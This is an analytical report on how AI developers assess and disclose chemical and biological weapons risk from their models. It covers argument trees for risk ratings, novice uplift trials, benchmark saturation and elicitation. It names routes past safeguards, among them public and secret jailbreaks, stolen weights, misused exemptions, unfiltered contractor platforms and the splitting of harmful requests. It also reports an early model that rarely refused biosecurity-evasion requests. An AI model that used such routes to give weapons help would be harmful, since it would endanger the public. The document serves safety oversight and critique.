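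| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | Pass mark on a test |
| Moonshot | Account of its training data | 2026 | Hazardous material removed | No statement of remaining risk |

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the best overall grade but ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and its work with outside testers. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment without telling the public how large it thinks the remaining risk is, so a high rating in that category does not mean that a company has disclosed its estimate.

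### What would show each statement to be false

A critic can refute a stated risk level only by showing that the true risk lies outside the range the word covers. This is hard to do for Anthropic's "low" because the company never gave the range. Meta's "moderate" was easier to test, because it would have been contradicted by a trial in which novices with the released model did significantly better at the key steps of an attack, though people could still argue about what counts as significant.

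A pass mark is the easiest claim to check, because anyone with the same questions and scoring rules can rerun the test. But the result depends heavily on the questions. In OpenAI's own tests of Astra's biological refusals, the model responded unsafely to 0.2% of severe requests and 3% of dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Both rates would meet a limit of 5%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, used different questions and found that a version of Astra with safeguards failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests it should have refused, more than three times that limit. SecureBio has noted that the answers safeguards let through can vary widely in how dangerous they are, so neither result measures the risk directly.

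Passing the test also limits the risk less than it seems to, and two models with the same score can pose different risks. Suppose that one model answers exactly 1 in 20 restricted queries, at random, and that an attacker can keep asking. Each answer takes 20 attempts on average, so an attacker who needs 30 answers would need about 600 attempts. Over several months, that is only a few a day, so the protection would come mostly from the company noticing the refused requests and closing the account. Now suppose that another model always refuses the same 95% of questions and always answers the rest. Asking again wouldn't help the attacker, and the danger would depend on whether the 5% includes the steps that novices can't manage alone.

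A developer's judgement that its safeguards are sufficient is harder to refute than the reasons behind it, because the developer can always reply that the safeguards were sufficient anyway. OpenAI, for example, trains the model's refusals separately from its filters so that they won't fail on the same requests. If one technique reliably got past both and kept working through weeks of questions, the argument for sufficiency would fail. The argument would also be seriously weakened if an ordinary user could find such a technique in an afternoon, because OpenAI relies on the search taking considerable time and effort.

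A recent test found a weakness in one layer of safeguards without refuting the whole claim. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early version of the model that, with its filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test on evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models had refused more often. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the finding didn't show that users could have got this help. But for a time, blocking these requests depended almost entirely on the filters, which weakens an argument that relies on several layers.

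When a developer makes no statement about the remaining risk, critics have no claim about it to refute. They can only check other claims, such as whether Moonshot removed the material or whether a GPT-6.2 model belongs in the High category. Outsiders therefore have to make the whole estimate of the remaining risk themselves. Silence isn't evidence that the risk is large, because a small developer with a weak model might have little to report.

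### Whether "sufficient" says more than "very low"

A company that calls its safeguards "sufficient" commits itself to more, in one respect, than one that calls the risk "very low", because it takes responsibility for the decision to release. Calling a risk "very low" leaves open whether the company should accept it, since the company could consistently add that even a very low chance of a pandemic is too high.

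Readers learn less about the size of the risk when a developer calls its safeguards "sufficient" than when it calls the risk "very low". One developer might release a model if the annual chance of severe harm is below 1 in 100, while another might insist on 1 in 100,000. Both could truthfully call their safeguards sufficient, although the first might be taking a thousand times the risk. "Very low" is also vague, but most readers would object if it turned out to mean a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that kills thousands.

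OpenAI's policy also forbids releasing a High model until its safeguards pass, so the public never sees one released with an unfavourable verdict. For anyone outside the company, the word "sufficient" therefore adds little to the fact that the model is available. The test can still change what the company does. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorized actions by the model, though not against biological risks. Such delays are better evidence of a demanding standard than the verdict is.

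Levels also show change better. When Anthropic revised its February rating because of the gap in its filters, readers could see that its view had worsened. If OpenAI found a similar gap, it might reasonably decide that its other safeguards were still enough and leave its published verdict unchanged. OpenAI could fix this by stating the highest probability of severe harm at which it would still release a model. "Sufficient" would then be a stronger claim than "very low", because it would have an upper limit that reviewers could check.

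## Laying out the argument behind a rating

Anthropic's February rating for known weapons is a single sentence, but the reasons for it fill 17 pages. Those pages contain test scores, descriptions of filters, monitoring plans and several redactions, and it isn't obvious which of these the conclusion depends on. One way to find out is to redraw the chapter as a tree, with the rating at the top, the claims that support it underneath, and the evidence for each claim below that.

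Anthropic has since done some of this work for a different risk, that of misaligned models (models that act on aims nobody intended). In August, it set out its case on them as eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the chapter on chemical and biological weapons is less formal, so readers still have to build the argument tree for that chapter themselves.

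### Building the tree

A reader can lay out the argument by starting with the conclusion and asking what would have to be true for it to follow. Some claims support the conclusion only together, so it no longer follows if any one of them is false. Others describe alternatives, such as the different ways an attacker could get past the safeguards. An attacker needs only one of these, so the developer has to show that each is unlikely.

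Then mark each claim by the support it has:

- Measured: someone ran a test or counted something.
- Judged: experts inside or outside the company gave an opinion.
- Assumed: the developer relies on the claim without showing evidence for it.
- Redacted: the public can't see it.

These marks show what kind of checking is possible. They aren't grades, because an expert can be right and a test can measure the wrong thing.

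| Step in the February argument | Support | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable models might help novices | Test scores, a planning trial, experts' conversations with the model | Partly measured, partly judged |
| A novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months | Anthropic's view of how complex such a project is | Assumed |
| Getting that much help would take a lasting way past the safeguards | Follows from the previous step if the filters run on all use | Assumed |
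| Each route to such a bypass is rare or unlikely | Rewards for finding jailbreaks, searches for them, vetting, security | Mixed, with one route redacted |
| The contribution to catastrophic risk is therefore very low | No calculation | Judged |

This argument covers only the models that Anthropic keeps under its stricter ASL-3 protections. For weaker models, Anthropic makes a shorter argument that they would add little risk even if an attacker had full access to them. If that's wrong, there are few other safeguards, because the blocking classifiers don't protect these models. One of the weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a major commercial product and scored 0.76 on a virology task, close to Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 0.8.

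### The eight routes

Anthropic lists eight ways an attacker might get lasting help from one of the stronger models.

| What the attacker does | Why Anthropic thought it rare or unlikely | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | It had learned of none since May 2025 | Measured, though a search can miss things |
| Finds a universal jailbreak alone | Extensive testing had turned up only a few, and most seemed to make the model's answers worse | Partly measured |
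| Gets a secret jailbreak from someone else | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, and buying it could expose the attacker | Judged |
| Exploits an exemption, by obtaining one or stealing a customer's access | Vetting, monitoring and security rules stand in the way | Judged, partly redacted |
| Steals the model's weights | Security is too strong for most attackers | Judged |
| Uses a copy that another thief has spread | The theft is hard, and the thief would have to share the copy without Anthropic shutting it down | Judged, partly redacted |
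| Redacted | Redacted | Redacted |
| Asks harmless-looking questions that add up to real help | Anthropic designed the filters to limit this | Assumed |

Anthropic thinks the publicly known jailbreak is the most likely of these. It says this would be a very significant threat without the blocking classifiers, because people can easily find techniques that defeat most models' trained refusals.

The reasons vary in quality. An attacker would indeed need several things to go right to buy a secret jailbreak. But Anthropic also assumes that most people who find one would rather report it for a reward of up to $45,000, and it admits that higher prices elsewhere could undermine the scheme. As for attackers who ask harmless-looking questions, Anthropic says only that it designed the filters with this tactic in mind, and it cites no test of whether they stop it.

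Eight unlikely routes can also add up to a much higher chance than any one of them alone. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of giving some attacker lasting help, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. The chance of a catastrophe would be much smaller, because the attacker would still have to make and use the weapon. But Anthropic never adds the routes together, and a "very low" total needs more support than eight separate judgements of "unlikely".

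The public knows only that Anthropic considers the redacted route less likely than the publicly known jailbreak. Anthropic says it made other cuts in the chapter for public safety, and that could well be the reason here too, since describing an unusual way past the safeguards might help someone use it. But a reader who checked everything else would still have to take Anthropic's assessment of this route on trust. External reviewers may not get to check it either, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires external review of a heavily redacted report only when the report covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

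The biggest problem with the February argument was that Anthropic had left out a route. Contractors used models without the filters on its human feedback platforms, which Anthropic later wrote that it "did not consider [...] as a risk surface", as The Next Web reported. Checking the eight listed routes would not have revealed this. In a footnote, Anthropic had considered periods when the filters were down and called them worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available. It expected such periods to be rare, but one had already lasted about nine months on the contractors' platforms.

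The tree therefore also needs the claim that the list of routes is complete, which Anthropic left unstated in February. Its August chapter on misalignment included such a claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient". thezvi rejected it, arguing that a company's answers to eight dangers it has thought of reveal little about how it would handle one it hasn't. thezvi was more open to lists for weapons, because making a weapon might involve a fixed set of pathways and bottlenecks. That may be true of the laboratory work, but the contractor gap came from Anthropic's incomplete knowledge of its own systems, and biology doesn't limit the number of such gaps.

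METR found a similar omission in another chapter of the February report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

### Which steps matter most

To find the steps that matter most, suppose that each claim is false and see what happens to the rating.

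The conclusion depends most on three claims: that attackers need sustained help, that the filters cover everyone, and that the list of eight routes is complete. If novices don't need sustained help, much of Anthropic's evidence about jailbreaks is irrelevant, because it is mainly about universal jailbreaks. If the filters don't run for some users, those users don't need any of the eight routes. Refuting the claim that the models can help novices, however, would support the rating, because the risk would then be lower than Anthropic thinks.

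The last step, from "each route is unlikely" to "the risk is very low", also needs more support than it gets. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains an earlier version of the same argument with a more modest conclusion. Anthropic aimed to show that it had put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm, and said it was "not currently feasible" to make confident quantitative statements about the risk. By February 2026, it was using much the same reasoning to assign a level of risk.

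Estimating the level of risk from the obstacles requires some idea of how many people will try, how many will give up, and how many of the rest will succeed. Anthropic says little about these numbers, except that past attacks have been rare and that AI could make future attacks more likely.

### Whether a short conversation could be enough

Anthropic thinks attackers need sustained help because making a biological weapon is complex and takes months. It expects people without expertise to keep running into problems and coming back with questions. In May 2025, it "provisionally excluded" from its main analysis any threat that didn't involve weeks or months of contact with the model. Anthropic had consulted Deloitte, SecureBio and participants in a workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, about its threat models in general, but it doesn't say what they thought of the assumption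 that attackers need sustained help.

An experiment by Anthropic shows that how strong filters look can depend on how many answers an attacker needs. The company invited the public to attack an early version of its filters by getting answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four managed all eight, and each of those four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Some of the others may have lost interest, and Anthropic later used different filters in its products.

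In February, Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It said it was "not in a position to have a confident view on this". It expected that attackers with months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continuing help. That's probably right, but a short conversation could be much less useful than months of advice and still be enough to carry out an attack.

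Anthropic's fallback argument is that its filters are also meant to block brief requests, and that many jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse, sometimes much worse. But it bases the claim about jailbreaks on "limited testing".

thezvi raised a more specific objection in August, while agreeing that sustained help is probably more dangerous. Someone trying to make a weapon may be held up by one problem, or a small fixed set of them, and a single exchange could be enough to solve it. thezvi also rejected the idea that a model with poor strategic judgement can't be much use in one conversation, because the attacker may be missing a particular piece of knowledge and have no need of a strategy.

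This objection is strongest for people with scientific training. Solving one problem for a novice still leaves many others. But the threat model covers individuals and small groups with modest resources, and some of them could have years of training. Anthropic's assumption is only about non-experts, so it could be correct about them and still fail for a trained biologist who is stuck on one step.

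The two-day planning trial with Claude Opus 4 comes closest to measuring the effect of brief help. The Claude group's higher scores suggest that the help made a difference, but the critical failures in their plans suggest that they would have needed more of it to succeed. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, the strongest model covered by the February rating. A better test would give some participants one session and others continuing access, then compare how far each group got with a harmless task of similar difficulty.

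The experts' disagreement about hands-on knowledge is also relevant here. If such knowledge matters a lot, novices will probably need repeated help, and may fail even with it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that difficult laboratory work won't always stop a determined attacker, but it is only indirect evidence about biology, since an explosive isn't a pathogen.

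### The different case for novel weapons

For novel weapons, Anthropic used a much simpler argument in February. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't substantially help a well-resourced team, or help a novice enough for them to do the work at all. The argument didn't depend on claims about sustained help or jailbreaks, and Anthropic mentioned filters only as something it might use for this threat later.

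Anthropic also argued that a catastrophe would require a well-resourced attempt, success in developing the weapon, and its release. It thought each step was plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". thezvi, who distrusts arguments of this form, pointed out that three steps isn't many and that Anthropic itself believes the first is probably happening. In February, the company had cited credible evidence of secret weapons programmes.

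The evidence about Opus 4.6 was mixed. It scored 0.60 on a test of creative biology on which people with doctorates scored 0.14. But experts who worked with it found that it sped up their research without consistently producing original ideas, and a trial with PhD-level scientists still turned up many critical failures. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most, so it's hard to know how much weight to give each result.

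Better models weaken an argument like this. By the time of Mythos 5, Anthropic was much less sure that its best model fell below the CB-2 threshold, and it had also changed the threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold only if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. A model that made the team twice as fast but couldn't replace the specialist would stay below the threshold.

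Under the February wording, a model below the threshold couldn't significantly help attackers, so a low risk followed fairly directly. The new wording allows a model below the threshold to help them a lot. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its models may already give significant uplift to the relevant attackers without meeting the new definition. The argument for a low risk therefore now needs claims about safeguards, or about how few groups would attempt an attack.

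### What Anthropic means by "a strong argument"

Anthropic's standard for arguments about known weapons applies to any developer whose models reach the CB-1 threshold. The developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using its products or by stealing its models' weights. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against opportunistic theft, along with restrictions on the model or quick action against misuse. The developer would also have to make a strong case that these measures are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent".

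Anthropic doesn't say how large an increase would be "significant", or what makes an argument strong. It chose this approach because it had found lists of required controls too rigid. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would ideally have third parties decide which arguments are adequate. The standard is part of its recommendations for the whole industry, and GovAI notes that Anthropic doesn't commit to following these unilaterally or unconditionally. But Anthropic expects to meet the standard continuously for known weapons.

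In February, Anthropic was unsure whether the standard applied to its stronger models, but said it met the standard anyway because the preceding pages made "a sufficiently strong case". That case was the whole argument about sustained help, filters and unlikely routes, which Anthropic both wrote and judged to be strong enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives one indication of how strong an argument needs to be. It describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which the company can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, so an argument that leaves the question open is too weak. By that measure, the argument about known weapons has a serious weakness, because Anthropic says it has no confident view on whether short conversations would be enough.

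The wording of the standard makes this weakness easy to miss. A safeguard can be very hard to get around "reliably" and "sustainably" and still fail once, which might be all a trained attacker needs. The standard also mentions products and stolen weights but not internal tools or contractors' platforms. Anthropic does recommend accounting for less restricted internal tools once models can automate research, so it was aware of the general problem. It left the wording for known weapons unchanged in July, about three months after the filters started running on the contractors' platforms.

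## Checking how much the models help an attacker

How much the safeguards matter depends on how much a model could help an attacker without them. If an unfiltered model gave a novice little more help than a search engine does, even the long gap on the contractors' platforms would barely have raised the risk. Nobody can test this by having people make a weapon, so developers use substitutes. The table below lists them from the weakest evidence of real help to the strongest.

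| Kind of test | What testers do | What a good result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Ask the model questions with known answers | The model has the knowledge | Whether a novice could ask for it, recognise it and use it |
| Agent task | Give the model a long task and software tools | The model can connect many steps by itself | Anything that needs hands or a laboratory |
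| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists question the model for days | Which stages it helps with, and where it goes wrong | How a novice would get on |
| Planning trial | Compare novices' written plans with and without the model | The model improves people's work on paper | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Laboratory trial | Compare novices' practical work with and without the model | The model improves people's work at the bench | Getting materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the steps together |

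### Benchmarks and saturation

Benchmarks are cheap and quick to run, and they make models easy to compare. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed eight developers' biological tests. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no published biological testing from four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

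Some benchmarks have questions much closer to the problems an attacker would face than others do. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers things that go wrong in real laboratory work, often with images, and expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. LAB-Bench covers biology more generally, and one part of it requires models to find errors inserted into published protocols. An attacker could just look up the correct protocol, so it is hard to tell from a high score on that part how much the model would help.

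A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. By June 2025, most of the public biology benchmarks were saturated, though the virology test was not. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 48.3% on the virology test, more than twice the experts' average. By then, all the models in its comparison beat the experts, and Anthropic reported the score only to track the trend.

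Ho and Berg argue that a model that fails these benchmark questions probably adds very little risk, but one that answers them well may or may not be dangerous. When models saturate the benchmarks, evaluators can no longer draw the first conclusion, which is the one benchmarks support best. This is the problem behind Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Ho and Berg didn't think the published tests were strong evidence that amateurs could make biological weapons with a model's help, but they thought the tests left this plausible enough to justify Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

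### Agent tasks and expert red-teaming

Agent tasks are harder than quizzes because an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Anthropic's long virology tasks, developed with SecureBio and two consultancies, test whether a model can plan the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, including designing the laboratory protocols. In February, the best scores among its more strictly protected models were 0.89 and 0.91, both above the threshold of 0.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the 0.89, beating Opus 4.6, which Anthropic considers more capable. Evidently, scores this high are no longer a reliable way to rank the models.

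For the red-teaming, staff from the consultancy Deloitte with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning Claude Opus 4, including a version that didn't refuse. They saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, along with critical errors that would stop many attackers. Specialists are good at this because they can spot an answer that sounds right but would fail in practice. But their expertise is also the method's main weakness as a test of how much the model helps novices, who may not know what to ask or which answers to throw away.

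### The planning trial

Planning trials test how well novices can write plans with a model's help. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, plans written with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those written with the internet alone (63% against 25%). That was just below the threshold of 2.8, and every plan contained critical failures.

The ratio is less precise than it looks. The Opus 4 score has a 13-point margin of error, and a small change in the internet group's score would have changed the ratio a lot. If that group had scored 20%, the same 63% would have been 3.15 times its score, well over the threshold.

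Ho and Berg also found the scoring hard to make sense of because the threshold might be impossible to reach. The system card for Claude 4 treated a fivefold uplift as the threshold for significant additional risk, but five times the baseline score of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could reach that. Anthropic hadn't published the range of scores or the marking scheme. It may have good security reasons to withhold the marking scheme, but it's harder to see how the range of possible scores would help an attacker.

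In its February 2026 report, Anthropic reused the result in the column for Opus 4.6 and noted that it hadn't repeated the trial. It did the same with Deloitte's red-teaming. So the two tests in that table that came closest to measuring help for a would-be attacker were both run on a model released nine months earlier.

Anthropic explained that it saves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it has to decide whether weaker safeguards are enough. That makes sense for choosing safeguards, because a trial wouldn't change the decision for a model that will get the strict ones anyway, but it makes less sense for rating risk. When a filter fails, the damage depends on how much the model can help an attacker, and Anthropic was measuring this least carefully for the models that could help most.

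### The laboratory trials

Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic tasks. Anthropic later said that the group with Claude did no better than the group with only the internet, but that everyone did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that hands-on knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought, and co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

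The larger study was evidently the one Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, since the forum helped fund it. The researchers call it the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

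The five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no protocols, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Nine people did, four of those with the models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%).

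| Quantity | How Hong and colleagues got it | Ratio, models to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks | Counted, as planned in advance | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing all three core tasks | Statistical model, fitted afterwards | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Completing one "typical" task | Statistical model, fitted afterwards | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The last row appears to be the source of the "1.42x uplift" that, according to thezvi, Anthropic cites in its August report. Hong and colleagues got it by pooling the results of all five tasks and predicting the ratio for a similar task that nobody had attempted. The range is a credible interval, so the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying inside it if the statistical model's assumptions are right. Under the same model, the chance that the AI helped at all was 85.5%. Quoting 1.42 without the range, or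 as the trial's main result, makes the evidence sound much firmer than it is.

The 1.42 figure is a ratio of success rates on a single task. It doesn't measure how much faster people worked or how much more likely they were to end up with a weapon. thezvi wasn't very worried by a figure of that size, and was more concerned about a tenfold acceleration or about people becoming able to do things they couldn't do at all.

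A trial this size could easily miss the second of those. Suppose 1 novice in 1,000 could finish a difficult project alone and 5 in 1,000 could with a model. That would be a fivefold uplift, but a trial with about 75 people in each group would most likely have no successes in either.

Some of the other results favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

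The models did badly at the DNA assembly task, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

These results don't settle the argument about hands-on knowledge either. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a skill experts had expected to be hard to pick up without a teacher. But very few people in either group got through the whole sequence.

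### A much larger effect on computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer. With AI models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three.

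The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The group that answered the written and multiple-choice questions also had just ten members, from fields such as English and philosophy. Still, the overall effect is large enough that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

Both teams used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so better models can't be the main reason Zhang and colleagues found so much more uplift. The difference in tasks is a likelier explanation, since a correct answer completes a computer problem, while someone in a laboratory still has to do the physical work. The same models can look nearly harmless if a developer cites the laboratory figure, or alarming if a critic cites the computer figure. The laboratory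 figure is closer to what matters for someone trying to make a weapon, but it's also far less certain.

### Why a small result may not carry over to newer models

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, but their result is compatible with quite a large effect, even for the models of 2025. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were around 6%. With so few successes, they estimate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

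Most of the work in the trial also relied on models older than GPT-5, which came out when only about two weeks were left. Planning trials show how quickly a result like this can go out of date. Anthropic points to a 2023 experiment with a similar design to its own, which found no significant difference between plans written with AI and plans written with the internet alone. By 2025, Anthropic was measuring uplifts of 1.53 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

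Some of the failures in the laboratory trial also look fixable. A model that gave people the right DNA sequences would have removed one of the main obstacles. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biology tasks and could provide significant uplift.

A more knowledgeable model might still not help novices much if they fail mainly because of clumsy technique or because they don't notice that their cells are dying. In the trial, people who used the AI more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But a trial of 2025 models can't show how much these problems would limit novices using models that are better at reading photographs and diagnosing mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

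Even a trial with current models would be an imperfect measure of the danger. Ho and Berg pointed out in advance that such a study could overstate the danger, because it gives people a working laboratory that an attacker would have to set up. The study could also understate the danger, because a real attacker might be more motivated and keep going for much longer than eight weeks.

### Weak elicitation and how to spot it

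Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to perform as well as it can. If they put in too little effort or lack skill, the model scores below its real ability and looks safer than it is.

Zhang and colleagues found a clear sign of this. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices who were using them, so the novices were missing some of the help the models could give. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is often the easiest way to ask what has gone wrong.

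Whether this is a flaw depends on what claim the trial is used to support. An average novice probably would use the models badly, so the laboratory trial may be fairly realistic for them. But a rating for catastrophic risk also has to cover the most capable people in the threat model, and someone with months to work could learn to ask better questions. A developer that tests a model without human participants can't blame weak results on novices' lack of skill.

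Readers can often detect weak elicitation by checking what resources the developer gave the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines a task on designing RNA sequences. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task, and gave the model two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At the post's prices, the tokens cost about $50, and two hours of a specialist's time cost at least $300. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They also thought the model had not reached the top score, so a larger budget might well have raised its score.

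A few other details are worth looking for in a system card:

- How many attempts the model had. Anthropic gave its models five tries at the long virology tasks, which suits a threat model in which the attacker can also try again.
- Whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. If it was, the developer has measured its budget as much as its model.
- What happened when the model refused. In one of their tests of models working alone, Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero, which is fair to a product with its safeguards on but understates what the model knows.
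- Whether an attacker could undo something the developer did in training. Anthropic removed some dangerous material from its training data, and acknowledges that a sophisticated thief could plausibly restore the lost abilities by training the stolen model further.

If a developer leaves all of this out, a low score is weak evidence of safety, because poor elicitation can hide a model's ability. High scores are less affected, because poor elicitation can't easily create an ability the model lacks.

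### What the newer system cards test

Anthropic's recent tests focus more on experts than novices. The company now largely accepts that its models could help an attacker with known weapons. Its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, so Anthropic no longer needs a novice trial to decide whether strict safeguards are necessary. Whether its models have reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, is still in dispute.

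One of the main tests of how much a model helps an attacker is a virology trial in which graders count the critical failures in protocols people write with the model's help. *Section 2*, hugobowne's published notes on the Mythos Preview card, gives an average of 4.3 failures with that model and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said in February that an average of 1.8 or more would be enough to rule out the danger. The Mythos Preview average was still well above that threshold, but it was about a third lower than the average for Opus 4.6, one generation earlier.

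The trend is hard to extend backwards because Anthropic's February report lists 5.6 failures for Opus 4.6 in what seems to be the same kind of trial. The two figures may come from different versions of the test or different groups of participants. A drop from 5.6 to 4.3 would be much smaller than one from 6.6 to 4.3.

The Mythos Preview card also covers automated tests for CB-1 and a test of how well the model can predict what a biological sequence does. *CB Threat Models*, by hugobowne, lists another trial built around catastrophic scenarios. These tests are useful for judging CB-2, but they don't show how much a current model would help an ordinary novice in a laboratory. That amount still matters even if a developer concedes that the help is significant, because significant help could mean doubling someone's chances or multiplying them by fifty.

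### The new wording of CB-2

In May 2026, Anthropic changed its test for CB-2 from whether a model can "significantly help" attackers to whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, The Next Web reports. Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern".

The change has some merit. Almost any good research assistant significantly helps a team of scientists, so the old wording risked covering models that made little difference to whether a weapon was built. Anthropic regards rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. If that's right, a model that replaces such an expert is far more dangerous than one that saves the team time on reading.

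The timing makes the change harder to defend. Anthropic made it in late May and published the card for Claude Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic's concessions there about the model's help to well-resourced attackers sound very much like a description of a model that had crossed the old threshold.

thezvi doesn't think that a developer should never relax its rules, since rules that can't be relaxed would have to start out weak. But thezvi wants a much higher bar for changing them when a particular model is about to test them. The purpose of a threshold is to commit a company in advance, before it has a product to release and a reason to find the old rule too strict.

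The new wording also makes ratings hard to compare over time. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below CB-2 in April and Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June. Between the two verdicts, the evidence became more worrying and the threshold changed, but someone who read only the verdicts would miss both changes. Anthropic could have made the two verdicts comparable by judging Mythos 5 under both wordings. Since it didn't, the safest course is to note the policy version next to each verdict and to compare results on tests that stayed the same.

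The new threshold is also harder to test. Researchers can check whether a model significantly helps a team by comparing teams that have it with teams that don't. To test whether it can replace a world-leading specialist, they would need to compare a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist, and such specialists are very rare. In practice, Anthropic has to rely heavily on the opinions of a few experts about whether the model's ideas and judgement are good enough.

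## Checking whether the safeguards cover all use

Safeguards can fail because a filter misses a harmful request or because the filter isn't running for some users. Anthropic's February 2026 report discusses missed requests much more than unfiltered use, although unfiltered use invalidated its rating for known weapons.

### A formula for both kinds of failure

Suppose that a share *u* of all harmful requests reach the model by routes where the filter doesn't run. Let *f* be the share of harmful requests that the model answers where the filter runs, and *g* the share it answers where the filter doesn't. Then:

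> Share of harmful requests answered = (1 − *u*) × *f* + *u* × *g*

Suppose a model receives 10,000 harmful requests, and 2% of them, or 200, arrive by an unfiltered route (all the rates in this example are invented). The model's own training makes it refuse some of these, so say it answers 60%, or 120. The filter checks the other 9,800 and lets through 0.5%, or 49, all of which the model answers. The model therefore answers 169 harmful requests, about 1.7%, and 120 of those came by the unfiltered route. Halving the share of requests that the filter lets through would cut the total to about 145. Applying the existing filter to the unfiltered route would cut it to 50.

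A developer can measure what share of its traffic is unfiltered, but *u* is the unfiltered share of harmful requests, and attackers choose where to send those. If attackers learned about the unfiltered route and half of the harmful requests moved to it, the model would answer about 30% of them, even if that route carried only a very small share of ordinary traffic.

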